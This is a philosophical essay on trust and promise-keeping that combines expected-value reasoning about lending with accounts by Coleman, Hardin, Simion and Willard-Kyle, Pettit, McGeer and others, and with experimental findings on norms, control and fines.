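Research on honesty in children shows more clearly how well a truster can predict someone's behaviour from their record. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Honesty in one setting had an average correlation of about 0.23 with honesty in another, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Situationists rightly stress how low this is. But if all pairs of settings were equally related, the average of a child's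 behaviour in ten settings would have a correlation of about 0.42 with behaviour in one new setting, and of about 0.75 with the average of ten new ones. A truster who has watched someone in many circumstances can therefore predict their general honesty quite well, but is much less able to predict whether they will repay a particular loan.

Doris grants that people can be reliable within limits. According to D'Cruz, he accepts stability (acting the same way when similar situations recur) but rejects consistency (acting well across different kinds of situation). He allows "local" traits, such as being courageous when sailing in rough weather with friends. The friend who repaid ten loans when acquaintances would have heard of a default has shown such a local trait, but it does not cover a secret loan.

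D'Cruz argues that accepting the situationists' view would have worse consequences than they realise, because someone who believed it could no longer trust people. He does not try to refute the view itself. In his main example, Ingrid has promised her dinner guests macaroons, and Seth has promised her not to eat them. D'Cruz thinks that if she buys ice cream on the way home in case Seth gives in, she does not trust him. To trust him, she must believe he can reliably resist temptation when more depends on it. A situationist cannot believe that of anyone, so she would have to protect herself against everybody, and she would also lose her grounds for gratitude and resentment.

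This seems too strong. Trust usually concerns a particular matter, so Ingrid may need only the local belief that Seth leaves food alone when he has promised to, and Doris allows her that. She may also have other reasons for buying ice cream, such as the chance that Seth will drop the plate. D'Cruz's argument is stronger where a trustee faces something new, because the truster then can't rely on a record of similar situations and has to believe something about the person.

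The promise experiments offer another reply to situationism, one that does not depend on what would happen if everyone believed situationism. Finding a dime is no reason to help someone, and the noise of a lawn mower is no reason to pass by an injured man, but having made a promise is a reason to return money. Vanberg's deciders treated two partners differently because they owed something to only one of them, and a trustworthy person ought to be sensitive to such obligations. D'Cruz reports a similar complaint from philosophers who defend the virtues, that situationists look only at behaviour and ignore the practical reasoning that belongs to a virtue.

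Situationists can answer that this reasoning often loses to trivial influences that people do not notice, as some of the cited experiments suggest. Doris advises a married person to decline a dinner invitation from a flirtatious colleague, since someone who sincerely values fidelity may still be unable to act on it after some wine. D'Cruz sees this as a lack of trust in oneself and speculates that believing in situationism could make people less trustworthy. But a person who declines because they take their promise seriously and know their weaknesses is more likely to keep it than someone who relies on their character, and their spouse has good reason to be glad of the refusal.

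## When an obligation is a reason to rely on someone

Most people in the promise experiments paid what they owed, but a lender has to decide about one borrower, sometimes within minutes. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) retells the story of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, late on a Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without a payment of £200,000, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The manager who took the call arranged the payment while the shipowner stayed on the line. The manager had no contract and relied only on the shipowner's word and his own opinion of the man's honesty and ability to pay.

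The shipowner owed Hambros the money from then on. But Coleman, a sociologist, compares the manager's decision to a bet, in which all that matters is how much he could win, how much he could lose and how likely he was to win. On this view, the shipowner's obligation was a reason to send the money only if it made repayment more likely.

### How likely is likely enough

Let *G* be what a truster gains if the trustee performs and *L* what the truster loses if the trustee does not, each compared with not relying on them at all. If *P* is the probability that the trustee performs, relying is worth *PG* − (1 − *P*)*L* on average. This is more than zero if

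*P* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Coleman writes the same condition in terms of odds, as *P*/(1 − *P*) > *L*/*G*. Suppose a friend who deals in second-hand furniture asks for £200 to buy stock and promises to return £250. *G* is £50 and *L* is £200, so the probability of repayment must be above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, an average of four in five such loans would be repaid, gaining £200 in total, and the one default would lose £200. If the manager at Hambros expected a profit of £2,000 on his £200,000, he had to be 99% sure of repayment.

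The condition assumes that the truster neither likes nor dislikes risk. A lender who could not pay the rent without the £200 would need better odds than four to one.

Coleman says that *P* is often the least well known of the three quantities. Trusters therefore look for information that will move their estimate of it well above or well below the critical point, so they can be confident of deciding correctly. An obligation is one such piece of information. In the earlier invented example, the borrower's sense of duty gets her through all four steps, and so makes her pay, about 65% of the time. This is below the critical point of 0.8, and a lender would lose an average of £37.50 on each such loan.

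Now suppose that she also wants to borrow from the same lender again, and that this would lead her to decide to pay in 60% of the cases in which duty does not. She may then pay to keep the lender happy even if she remembers the money as a gift. The probability that she recognises the debt, is moved by it and lets that motive prevail is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.684. Wanting another loan leads her to decide to pay in 60% of the remaining cases, which adds 0.19 and makes about 0.874. She could still fail to carry out the payment, for example because her bank account is frozen, so the probability that she repays is 0.874 × 0.95, or about 0.83. The lender now gains about £7.50 on average.

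A borrower with equally strong self-interest but no sense of duty would pay with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. Neither motive alone would justify the loan, but the two together do. An obligation can therefore be a good reason to rely on someone even when it would not be enough on its own.

### A default entitlement to trust

A lender who has just met the borrower has no figures like these, but Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that it can still be reasonable to trust the borrower. In their terms, "reductivists" think that trust always needs positive reasons, and "anti-reductivists" think that it sometimes needs none. Reductivists have trouble explaining how young children can reasonably trust their parents, since the children cannot assess evidence about them. Anti-reductivists risk endorsing gullibility, such as trusting a conspiracy theorist just because he says he has done his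 research.

Simion and Willard-Kyle defend a modest anti-reductivism. On their view, if a norm operative in some context obliges a person to do something, others are entitled by default to trust that person to do it. This entitlement requires no supporting evidence, but evidence against trusting can remove it. It covers only the act that the norm requires, so a lender could be entitled to trust a stranger to repay a loan without being entitled to trust him in general. The entitlement is epistemic, not moral, so a father might be entitled to trust his daughter to follow certain gender norms even though his trust is morally objectionable.

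Their argument relies on a claim they call compliance contractarianism. Like Hobbes, they think people are better off giving up some freedom to live under shared norms. They also argue, for several reasons, that such norms motivate people even when it would benefit them to break the norms.

- People visibly follow norms at some cost to themselves. Drivers stop at lights that have just turned red, and parents keep contagious children at home.
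- Norms that people stop following tend to disappear, as the custom of addressing other adults as "Mr" or "Ms" is doing. The survival of a norm is therefore some evidence that people follow it.
- Other people punish violations, if only by honking or glaring.
- Following a norm becomes a habit. Few people joining a queue consider whether to push in.
- A rational person with no motive to break a norm does best to comply with it, and we may assume that people are rational unless we have evidence otherwise.

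The last reason applies only where a truster has least to fear. A borrower always has some motive to keep the money, as Hume's knave would point out. Also, everyone can see someone jump a queue or run a red light, so obedience to those rules is weak evidence about how people will treat a secret loan. The experiments on promises are better evidence, because online workers who could have broken a promise undetected hardly ever did.

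### Ultimatum games

Simion and Willard-Kyle draw their experimental evidence from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money and played once, the first would make the smallest possible offer and the other would accept it, because it is better than nothing.

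People rarely play this way. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected about 16% of offers. Simion and Willard-Kyle take the rejections to show that responders will give up money to enforce a norm of fairness. Proposers know this, so fair offers become the sensible choice even for those who would rather make unfair ones.

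These games are better evidence that people enforce norms than that they follow them unprompted. A proposer who offers 40% may value fairness or only fear rejection. Researchers can separate the two with the dictator game, in which the second player must accept whatever the first gives. In Christoph Engel's 2011 review, 64% of people gave something, and the average gift was about 28%. So people still seem to act fairly without enforcement, but less so.

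Most ultimatum games have small stakes, but Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested much larger ones in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, a 2015 blog post on the experiment, they ran it in Indian villages and raised the stakes a thousandfold, up to about a year's income. They also nudged proposers towards unfair offers to get enough low offers to study. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage, and at the highest stakes only one of 24 rejected an offer.

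Simion and Willard-Kyle do not find this result surprising, because people can care about enforcing a norm and still care more about a year's income. But it should worry a truster, who needs the norm most when a lot is at stake. As *L* grows, the lender needs a higher *P*, but one of the things meant to keep *P* high gets weaker.

How serious this is depends on whether real enforcement works like the game. A responder punishes an unfair proposer by giving up the money on offer, so punishing costs more as the sum grows. But a cheated lender has already lost the money, and has more reason to complain about a large loss than a small one. Compliance also may not follow enforcement very closely. Employees in the wallet experiment were more likely to report a wallet if it held more money, although they were unlikely to be punished for keeping it.

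### What removes the entitlement

Simion and Willard-Kyle illustrate the limits of the entitlement with a norm that pedestrians should cross the road only at designated crossings. A driver new to Glasgow has a default entitlement to trust pedestrians to follow it. If she finds out that people there cross wherever they like, she loses the entitlement for every pedestrian, even those she has no particular reason to suspect. A driver who doesn't know this but should, for example because she has lived in Glasgow for six years, loses it too.

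They decline to say how many violations it takes, because this depends on the kind of entitlement and on what is at stake. A driver might be entitled to believe that the man on the pavement will stay there, and still be wrong to drive as if this were certain. Coleman's condition explains why. If she gains a few seconds by not slowing down and risks killing someone, *L* is so much larger than *G* that even a pedestrian who obeys the norm 999 times in 1,000 is not reliable enough. The default entitlement concerns what she may believe about him, and she must also consider *G* and *L* to decide whether to act on that belief.

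### Evidence that the truster has

In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin objects to theories that base trust on an objective assessment of its risks and benefits, because people have to choose using the knowledge they have. A person whom others have often let down may reasonably trust less than a luckier neighbour, though both live among the same people. Hardin holds that trusting someone is believing that they are trustworthy, so a truster needs some ground for believing this of the particular person in the particular matter. Simpson disagrees with Hardin about much else, but he also holds that trust should normally follow the evidence, so that people trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy.

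The two sides disagree most clearly about whether the truster needs to have the reasons for trust. A reductivist can object that Simion and Willard-Kyle's account still relies on reasons, because the fact that people generally follow norms is a reason to trust them. Simion and Willard-Kyle reply that there can be a reason to trust somebody without the truster having it. For example, people can reasonably expect others to queue without having a theory of the social contract. On this view, the general reliability of such trust entitles people to it directly, whether or not they know that it is reliable.

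Hardin's account rules this out, because a fact that the truster does not know cannot make the truster's belief reasonable. But he does not require personal acquaintance, since he counts close, repeated dealings as only one source of the knowledge that trust depends on. An adult who has spent thirty years among people who mostly pay their debts knows something relevant, if not much, about a stranger who asks for a loan. A demand for evidence about the particular person is therefore less strict than it sounds, since facts about people in her position are also evidence about her.

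### Red lights, a stranger's house and a trickster

Simion and Willard-Kyle point out that we trust a driver we have never met to stop at a red light. The example is less difficult for Hardin than it looks, because anyone who has crossed roads for years has seen thousands of cars stop. Drivers also have an interest in avoiding a collision, and Hardin would say that we rely on that interest without trusting the drivers. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill counts crossing at the lights among the easy cases, in which people can usually find some evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation.

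A better test would be a traveller on her first day in an unfamiliar country. She sees the traffic signal turn red but doesn't know whether drivers there stop for it. Simion and Willard-Kyle would let her trust them by default, while Hardin would let her do so only because of what she knows about drivers elsewhere. Either way, she would be wise to watch a few cars first, since that takes less than a minute and a mistake could be fatal.

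The childcare case is harder for Simion and Willard-Kyle. They mention it as a worry for anti-reductivists, since it would be reckless to leave children at a stranger's house without serious research. But once the stranger has agreed to look after the children, an operative norm obliges him to, so their thesis seems to give the parents a default entitlement to trust him. The best reply is that the parents may be entitled to believe he will look after the children but not to act on that belief. If they think serious harm to a child would be 100,000 times worse than missing an evening out, they need the probability that he will look after the children to be above 0.99999, and no general fact about strangers could assure them of that.

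Obligation is relevant to the parents' choice, as an emergency shows. Suppose one child has stopped breathing properly and the parents have to take him to hospital, leaving his sister with a neighbour they barely know. The neighbour is no more trustworthy than he was that morning, and his obligation is the same as on any other evening. Only *G* has changed, and it may now be large enough that an ordinary person's sense of duty towards a child is a sufficient reason to leave her with him.

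Confidence tricksters exploit the link between obligation and expectation. O'Neill's *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) lists con artists and false promisers among those who cultivate other people's trust to breach it, and who often get away with it. A trickster is as obliged to keep a promise as an honest person is. Simion and Willard-Kyle accept that the victim of a good con may be entitled to trust someone who is not trustworthy.

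A stranger's promise can be unreliable even where nearly everyone is honest. Suppose that each year 20 stranded travellers each ask one stranger at a railway station for the fare home and promise to send it back, while one trickster makes the same request 300 times. Of the 21 people who ask, 20 are honest, but only 20 of the 320 requests are, or about 6%. A passer-by who trusted a request because most people keep their promises would badly misjudge it, because honest people seldom need to make this one.

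A passer-by who has heard of the trick, or ought to have, loses any default entitlement to trust the man. The difficult case is a passer-by who could not have known. Simion and Willard-Kyle's thesis implies that she is entitled to trust him, but they explain the entitlement by the reliability of trust in people who are under a norm, and her trust is not reliable at that station. They can defend the thesis by answering that the relevant reliability is that of trusting promises in general. On Hardin's view, her trust was reasonable if she used what she knew, and the trickster was untrustworthy all along.

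### Whether the obligation does the work

These cases suggest that the main predictor of what people will do is how they have been observed to behave. Glasgow's pedestrians are under a norm that nobody should count on them to follow, while Kant's neighbours could count on his walk although he owed it to no one. If a truster knows how often people in some position do a thing, learning that they are obliged to do it may add nothing, because the frequency already includes the effect of the obligation.

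Simion and Willard-Kyle use "norm" broadly, including norms that no society practises, but their evidence supports their view only for norms that people generally observe. Suppose that well-off people are morally obliged to give a tenth of their income to famine relief. A hungry family that knew nothing else about a particular rich man would have no good reason to expect his money. Hardly anybody would glare at him for keeping it, he has no habit of giving it away, and he may never have recognised the duty. Simion and Willard-Kyle could say that everyone knows most rich people don't give that much, and that this removes the family's entitlement to expect the money. But then the general failure to comply explains the verdict, just as general compliance did in the queue case.

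An obligation can still help predict what someone will do when there are no direct observations of similar cases. The furniture dealer's lender may never have seen her repay £200, or seen anyone repay a loan for furniture. But if the lender knows she has promised to repay, the lender also knows which act she has reason to regard as owed, and so which past observations are relevant. Records of promise-keeping are more informative about her than records of what dealers do with spare cash. Similarly, a prediction about the online workers that ignored the promise would have greatly underestimated how many of them would pay.

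### Why blame does not depend on prediction

A person who should not have relied on a promise can still blame whoever broke it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg, in which a teenager tells his parents he will be home by midnight but is late. In Goldberg's terms, his parents are practically entitled to hold him responsible, even if they were never epistemically entitled to believe he would be responsible. Goldberg uses this distinction against philosophers who think people ought to believe a speaker merely because the speaker has taken responsibility for what he says.

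The difference arises because a prediction concerns everything that might stop a person from performing, while blame concerns what they owed and whether they had an excuse. The illustrative borrower fails to pay from duty 35% of the time, which breaks down as follows.

| Where the payment fails | Share of all loans | Can the lender blame her? |
|---|---|---|
| She does not recognise the debt | 5% | Only if her mistake was careless or convenient |
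| She recognises it and is not moved | 9.5% | Yes, unless something like depression excuses her |
| She is moved, but another motive prevails | 17.1% | Usually |
| She tries to pay and something prevents it | 3.4% | Not if she could not have foreseen it |

All these failures count equally against lending to her. But about three-quarters of them come from the second and third rows, where a lender who foresaw the failure would have as good a complaint as one who did not, because if foreseeing a default excused it, borrowers with the worst records would owe the least.

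Whether we expect someone to meet an obligation affects what we can complain about if they don't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is relying on someone and believing they will perform, from affective trust, in which the truster also expects that the person ought to perform and will do so for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed. A lender who expected his relative to default can say that she owes him the money, but he can't truthfully say "I trusted you." Parents who believed their son may have both complaints.

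Simion and Willard-Kyle observe that people get far angrier with someone who pushes into a queue than a minute's delay deserves, and they attribute this to a violation of trust. That explains the anger of a shopper who expected everyone to wait. But commuters at a station where people push in every morning are angry too, though they have long expected it. Their anger is easier to explain as a response to being wronged.

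### Placing trust where it belongs

O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejects the common aim of increasing trust for its own sake. Bernard Madoff's clients were mistaken to trust him and lost billions, and some parents were mistaken to distrust the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles by refusing it. People need to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which requires judging particular people and particular commitments. O'Neill says she might trust her bank with her current account but not with her life savings, or her doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack.

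Coleman's condition is one way to make trust proportionate. Rearranged, it implies that a lender should risk no more than *G* × *P*/(1 − *P*). If the gain is £50, the limits are as follows.

| Probability that the borrower pays | Most that the lender should risk |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | £50 |
| 0.65 | £93 |
| 0.83 | £244 |
| 0.95 | £950 |
| 0.99 | £4,950 |

On these figures, it would be reasonable to lend the borrower in the example up to £90 relying only on her sense of duty, and up to £200 if she also hoped to borrow again. The limits rise steeply as the probability of repayment approaches certainty, so a small error in estimating a very reliable person's reliability can change the limit a good deal. The limits also assume that this probability stays the same as the loan grows, but it may well fall.

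O'Neill explains why good estimates are difficult to get. Untrustworthy people have to hide their dishonesty, because an obviously false commitment persuades nobody. Commentators also report betrayals and ignore ordinary reliability, perhaps because they assume it is normal. This may partly explain why people underestimated how many of the online workers would keep their promises. Personal experience can also make people underestimate others' reliability. A lender who loses £200 to a dishonest borrower knows about it, but cannot find out that ten honest borrowers they turned away would have paid.

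## What the truster can do when duty is not enough

A lender who doubts a borrower can refuse the loan or try to give the borrower a further motive to repay. Faulkner lists four general motives for cooperating, taken from Bernard Williams: fear of sanctions, self-interest in the particular case, valuing cooperation, and valuing friendly relations with the other person. Courts and penalties supply the first, and a continuing relationship supplies the second, as in Hardin's repeated exchanges. Some philosophers think that trusting a person can itself give them a motive.

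### Contracts and courts

Hume discusses enforcement in *Of the source of allegiance*, a section of the *Treatise*. He argues that keeping promises and obeying governments are separate duties, each useful to society in its own way. Some of his predecessors had instead held that people must obey governments because they have promised to. Hume thinks that if promises had only their own obligation, without the backing of government, they would have "but little efficacy" in large and civilised societies. Too few people would keep them, though he does not deny that they would still bind people.

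Hardin uses this remark to explain how strangers can make large agreements, such as a twenty-year house purchase, which nobody would risk without a court to enforce the payments.

Hardin also points out that contract law usually limits the loss from a broken agreement rather than compelling anyone to perform it. If a builder abandons a half-finished kitchen, a court will rarely order him back to work, but it will normally make him pay the extra cost of hiring someone else. Loans are a partial exception, because the borrower owes money and a court can order her to pay it. But a court cannot collect from someone who has nothing, and suing takes time and money.

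Limiting the loss can be enough to make reliance reasonable. In the earlier example, a furniture dealer borrows £200 and promises to return £250, so the lender needs the probability of repayment to be above 0.8. If a contract would let the lender recover enough in court, after costs, to reduce the loss from £200 to £80, that threshold falls to 80/130, or about 0.62. A borrower whose sense of duty makes her pay 65% of the time is then worth lending to. The lender gains an average of £4.50 per loan, instead of losing £37.50 without the contract, even if the contract has no effect on how she behaves. If she also fears being sued, she is more likely to repay.

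Hardin distinguishes institutions that support trust from those that replace it. Contract law can support trust by protecting against the worst outcomes, which leaves two people free to trust each other about the rest. A homeowner with a contract may let the builder decide how to run the pipes behind the plaster, where no one will look for years. An agent who holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive replaces trust, because neither side needs to judge whether the other is honest. In *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), Hardin, Karen Cook and Margaret Levi argue that large modern societies depend mostly on arrangements that make trust unnecessary.

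Faulkner would describe the builder's contract differently. He thinks trusting someone means forgoing precautions, such as locking one's diary in a desk or following a handshake with an enforceable contract. On this view, the homeowner who signs a contract does not trust the builder to finish the kitchen. This is compatible with Hardin's point, since the homeowner takes no precaution about the pipes.

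### Monitoring and fines

Enforcement is less attractive if it weakens existing willingness. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with pairs of students. One student, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the principal, started with none and received two points for each one the agent gave up. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or to require a minimum contribution. Agents said in advance how many points they would give up in either case.

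Control reduced what agents gave when the minimum was low. With a minimum of 5 points, agents gave an average of 25.1 if left free and 12.2 if controlled. With a minimum of 10, they gave 23.0 and 17.5, and with a minimum of 20, the two averages were about the same. Control would help the principal if agents cared only about money, since they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. But weak control did the most damage, because it offended willing agents and extracted little from selfish ones. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

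Whether a minimum is worth imposing depends on how many people would give nothing without it. Suppose selfish agents give 0 when free and 10 under a minimum, while willing agents give 30 when free and 20 under a minimum. Imposing the minimum gains the principal 10 from each selfish agent and loses 10 from each willing one, so it benefits the principal only if more than half of the agents are selfish.

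Later experiments suggest that the hidden cost is real but often smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 students. Agents again held back when controlled, but usually not by enough to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a replication catalogue entry, lists the outcome as mixed. How the minimum is set also seems to matter. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found that when two people had an informal agreement, a minimum that both had accepted often did not reduce effort, perhaps because people don't take offence at a rule they helped to make.

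The best-known field experiment on penalties, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at the six centres roughly doubled. It stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week.

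Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations. One is that parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. On this account, the fine interfered with recognising the duty, one of the four steps. The other is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and they learned from the fine that the worst the centre would do was charge them $3. In that case, the fine may have removed a vague fear and left their sense of duty unchanged. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it covered only ten centres.

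Studies of other fines have found mixed effects. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues (2010) found that patients stayed longer when Norwegian hospitals could fine local authorities that were slow to collect patients who were ready to leave. But Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012) found that customers of a video rental chain were more likely to return videos on time after paying a late fee, especially a large one, though the effect soon faded. The customers' relationship with the chain had always been commercial, so a late fee was unlikely to change what they thought they owed.

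This is a reason for a lender to be careful about token penalties between friends. A friend who is embarrassed to owe £100 might stop feeling embarrassed if charged £3 a month for lateness, and might think the arrangement reasonable. A court's power to recover the whole debt is different, because it does not offer her any terms for keeping the money.

### Pettit's argument that trust gives a reason to perform

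Philip Pettit argues in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) that being trusted can motivate people without any penalty. People usually rely on someone because they think the person is loyal, virtuous or prudent, so relying on someone openly conveys a favourable opinion. Pettit distinguishes goods such as money, which people get through what others do, from goods such as being liked, respected or admired, which depend on others' attitudes. He thinks everyone wants some of the second kind. Faulkner sets out Pettit's argument as follows.

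1. In some situations, an act of trust signals to the trustee, and to any witnesses, that the truster thinks well of the trustee or presumes that they are trustworthy.
2. The trustee is likely to want the good opinion of the truster and the witnesses, either for its own sake or for what it brings.
3. This desire will tend to give the trustee a reason to do what the truster is relying on them to do.
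4. So a truster who recognises these facts may have a reason to trust somebody even without any reason to believe that the person was already trustworthy.

On this argument, lending someone £100 without asking for security shows her that the lender thinks she is honest. She can keep the lender's good opinion only by repaying. The argument does not require her to have cared about the debt beforehand or to expect to borrow again.

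Pettit thinks this works between strangers who deal with each other only once, which would make it an internal solution to the problem of trust. Faulkner objects that the second premise is too weak. If trustees are only "likely" to want good opinion, a truster who knows nothing about this particular trustee cannot be sure that she wants it. Even if everyone wanted good opinion for its own sake, that desire might not prevail, because the trustee normally has other interests, including an interest in the money. The truster would need grounds for thinking that the desire for good opinion is the trustee's only or strongest motive, and someone ignorant of her motives has no such grounds.

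Faulkner is right that Pettit has not solved the problem of trust under complete ignorance. But a lender does not need the borrower's desire for his good opinion to prevail every time. The borrower in the earlier example decides to pay out of duty in 68.4% of cases and carries out 95% of her decisions, so her probability of paying is 0.65. If the desire leads her to decide to pay in half of the remaining cases, that probability rises to 0.80, the critical point for the furniture loan. If it does so in only a quarter of them, the probability is about 0.72, and the lender should still refuse.

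The desire for esteem is also of little use to the truster when nobody will know about a default. Hume's secret borrower still has a reason to care, because the lender will know. Someone who can pass a default off as bad luck has much less reason. Wanting to look good explains little of the online workers' honesty, since hardly any of them took the chance to hide a broken promise. The recent trust games gave little sign that people return money because they are trusted.

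### Empowering trust and the family car

Pettit later developed a more ambitious account with Victoria McGeer in *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017). They argue that trustworthiness involves an ability to respond to other people's reliance, and that this ability is not fixed in advance. Trusters who make it plain that they are counting on someone give that person a reason to perform, and can also make them better at appreciating and acting on such reasons. In Pettit's earlier argument, a borrower who does not care about her duty repays the loan to keep the lender's good opinion. According to the empowering theory, the lender's trust can make her more responsive to the lender's reliance itself.

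Alfano, in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in which putting trust in people can lead them "to become or at least simulate trustworthiness". The two outcomes look alike at first, because either kind of borrower will repay while the lender is watching, but only one who has become trustworthy will also repay a loan the lender has forgotten.

Therapeutic trust is trust that aims to make the trustee more trustworthy. The standard example is parents who lend a teenager the family car, although her record gives them little reason to expect her to return it on time and undamaged. According to *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust* (Cohen, 2023), McGeer thinks that hope helps to motivate such parents, and that they can have a reason to trust their daughter as a way of stimulating her capacities, without weighing the evidence that she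 is trustworthy.

The parents may seem to be pretending. Pettit's first premise is that trust signals a good opinion, and these parents do not have the opinion that lending the car appears to signal. If their daughter realises this, she may conclude that they are managing her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related difficulty that people may not be able to will themselves to trust without evidence. McGeer's emphasis on hope helps with both problems. The parents can honestly hope that their daughter will be careful this time, and let her see that hope, without believing that she has always been careful.

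Therapeutic trust can also be more responsive to evidence than it looks. Suppose the parents value the convenience of the loan at £20 and would lose £500 if she damaged the car. Lending it is then worthwhile only if the probability that she will drive carefully exceeds about 0.96. Her record when she borrowed the car without permission suggests 0.9. But if being trusted would raise the probability to 0.97, lending her the car is reasonable, because what matters is how she will behave if they trust her. How she behaved when nobody trusted her is poor evidence of that. The parents still need some reason to think that trust will have this effect, which parents tend to overestimate.

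Some risks are also not the truster's to take, because they fall on people who never agreed to them. A shopkeeper who puts a convicted thief on the till mostly risks his own money, but parents who lend a careless teenager the car to teach her responsibility also risk a pedestrian's life. They could start with a smaller act of trust, such as leaving her alone in the house for a weekend.

### Accepting an invitation to be trusted

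Marc Cohen and John Dienhart describe trust as an invitation. As Cohen explains it, a person who wants to trust someone to do something invites them to acknowledge and accept an obligation to do it. If the trustee accepts, they are obliged to do it, and the truster can rely on that commitment. The trustee can also start by inviting someone to rely on them. The acceptance may be explicit, as with a promise, or implicit in a role, as when a doctor undertakes to treat patients with due care.

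Cohen contrasts this with accounts that treat trust as an expectation. A business that expects its regular supplier to deliver on time might do without a written contract because the risk is low and the saving is worthwhile. If that were all trust involved, he argues, the supplier would have no part in it and might not even know about it. On his account, the supplier owes the delivery because it has accepted something.

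This explains how trust can create a duty, but the duty doesn't by itself give the trusted person a motive to fulfil it. Hume's sensible knave would accept every invitation to be trusted in order to get the money. He would then have the same duty to repay it as an honest borrower, but he would keep the money. Cohen's account allows for this, since he accepts that some people are untrustworthy.

The invitation can still help at particular steps. Someone who has said "yes, I'll pay you back by the first" is unlikely to remember the money as a gift, so accepting makes the duty easier to recognise. Most people are also motivated by a clear commitment of their own, as in the promise experiments. And if a friend will take £100 but avoids saying that she will return it, the lender learns something useful before handing over any money.

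Cohen also argues that we have a moral reason to trust, apart from any benefit. Relying on someone's commitment treats them as a moral agent, a person whom commitments can move. He denies that this creates a duty to trust everybody, since people who have proved dishonest or incompetent may forfeit this kind of respect. The moral reason makes trusting more valuable, but it does not make the person more likely to keep the commitment. It could justify lending a newcomer £20 at slightly unfavourable odds, but not lending them the money for your rent.

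Respect also matters when a truster chooses whom to control. Cohen draws on Jason D'Cruz's work on distrust that comes from prejudice. In D'Cruz's example, from Barack Obama's memoir, an older woman in Obama's grandparents' building became agitated when he entered the lift behind her, told the manager that he was following her, and would not apologise when she learned that he lived there. D'Cruz infers that people should be sceptical of their own feelings of distrust. A lender who demands security only from certain kinds of people may insult them and, judging by how Kosfeld and Falk's agents behaved, may make some of them less willing to pay.

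### Trustworthy or merely reliable

Suppose these methods work, and one borrower now pays every debt because she fears the courts, while another does so because she wants people to think well of her. Faulkner would call the first merely reliable. He thinks trustworthiness includes reliability but also requires acting in response to someone's dependence, and that a trustworthy act is the appropriate thing to do, in a sense close to a moral one. Williams has a broader view of trust, which he thinks involves expecting some motive but no specific kind. Expecting someone to be sensitive to punishment might therefore be enough to make relying on them rational. Hardin likewise counts sanctions among the things that can make people trustworthy.

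The borrower who wants esteem is harder to classify. She responds to the lender's reliance, because the lender's trust gives her an opinion to live up to. Pettit, who means little more by "trustworthy" than "reliable", can easily call her trustworthy. Jones, whose account requires the truster's reliance to count as a reason, could object that it counts for this borrower only while somebody can think well of her. Her motive is also awkward, because she wants the lender to think her loyal or honest, and would lose some of that good opinion if the lender learned that she repaid only to get it.

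McGeer and Pettit can reply that many people begin this way. A teenager who at first brings the car back on time to impress her parents may come to care that they need it in the morning. If so, wanting esteem could be a stage in becoming trustworthy, and a parent would be foolish to discourage it.

While the supervision continues, a truster cannot tell whether this has happened, because the record would be the same either way. The friend who repaid ten loans among watchful acquaintances would have had the same record in both cases. To learn more, the lender has to leave some money unprotected, preferably no more than they can afford to lose.
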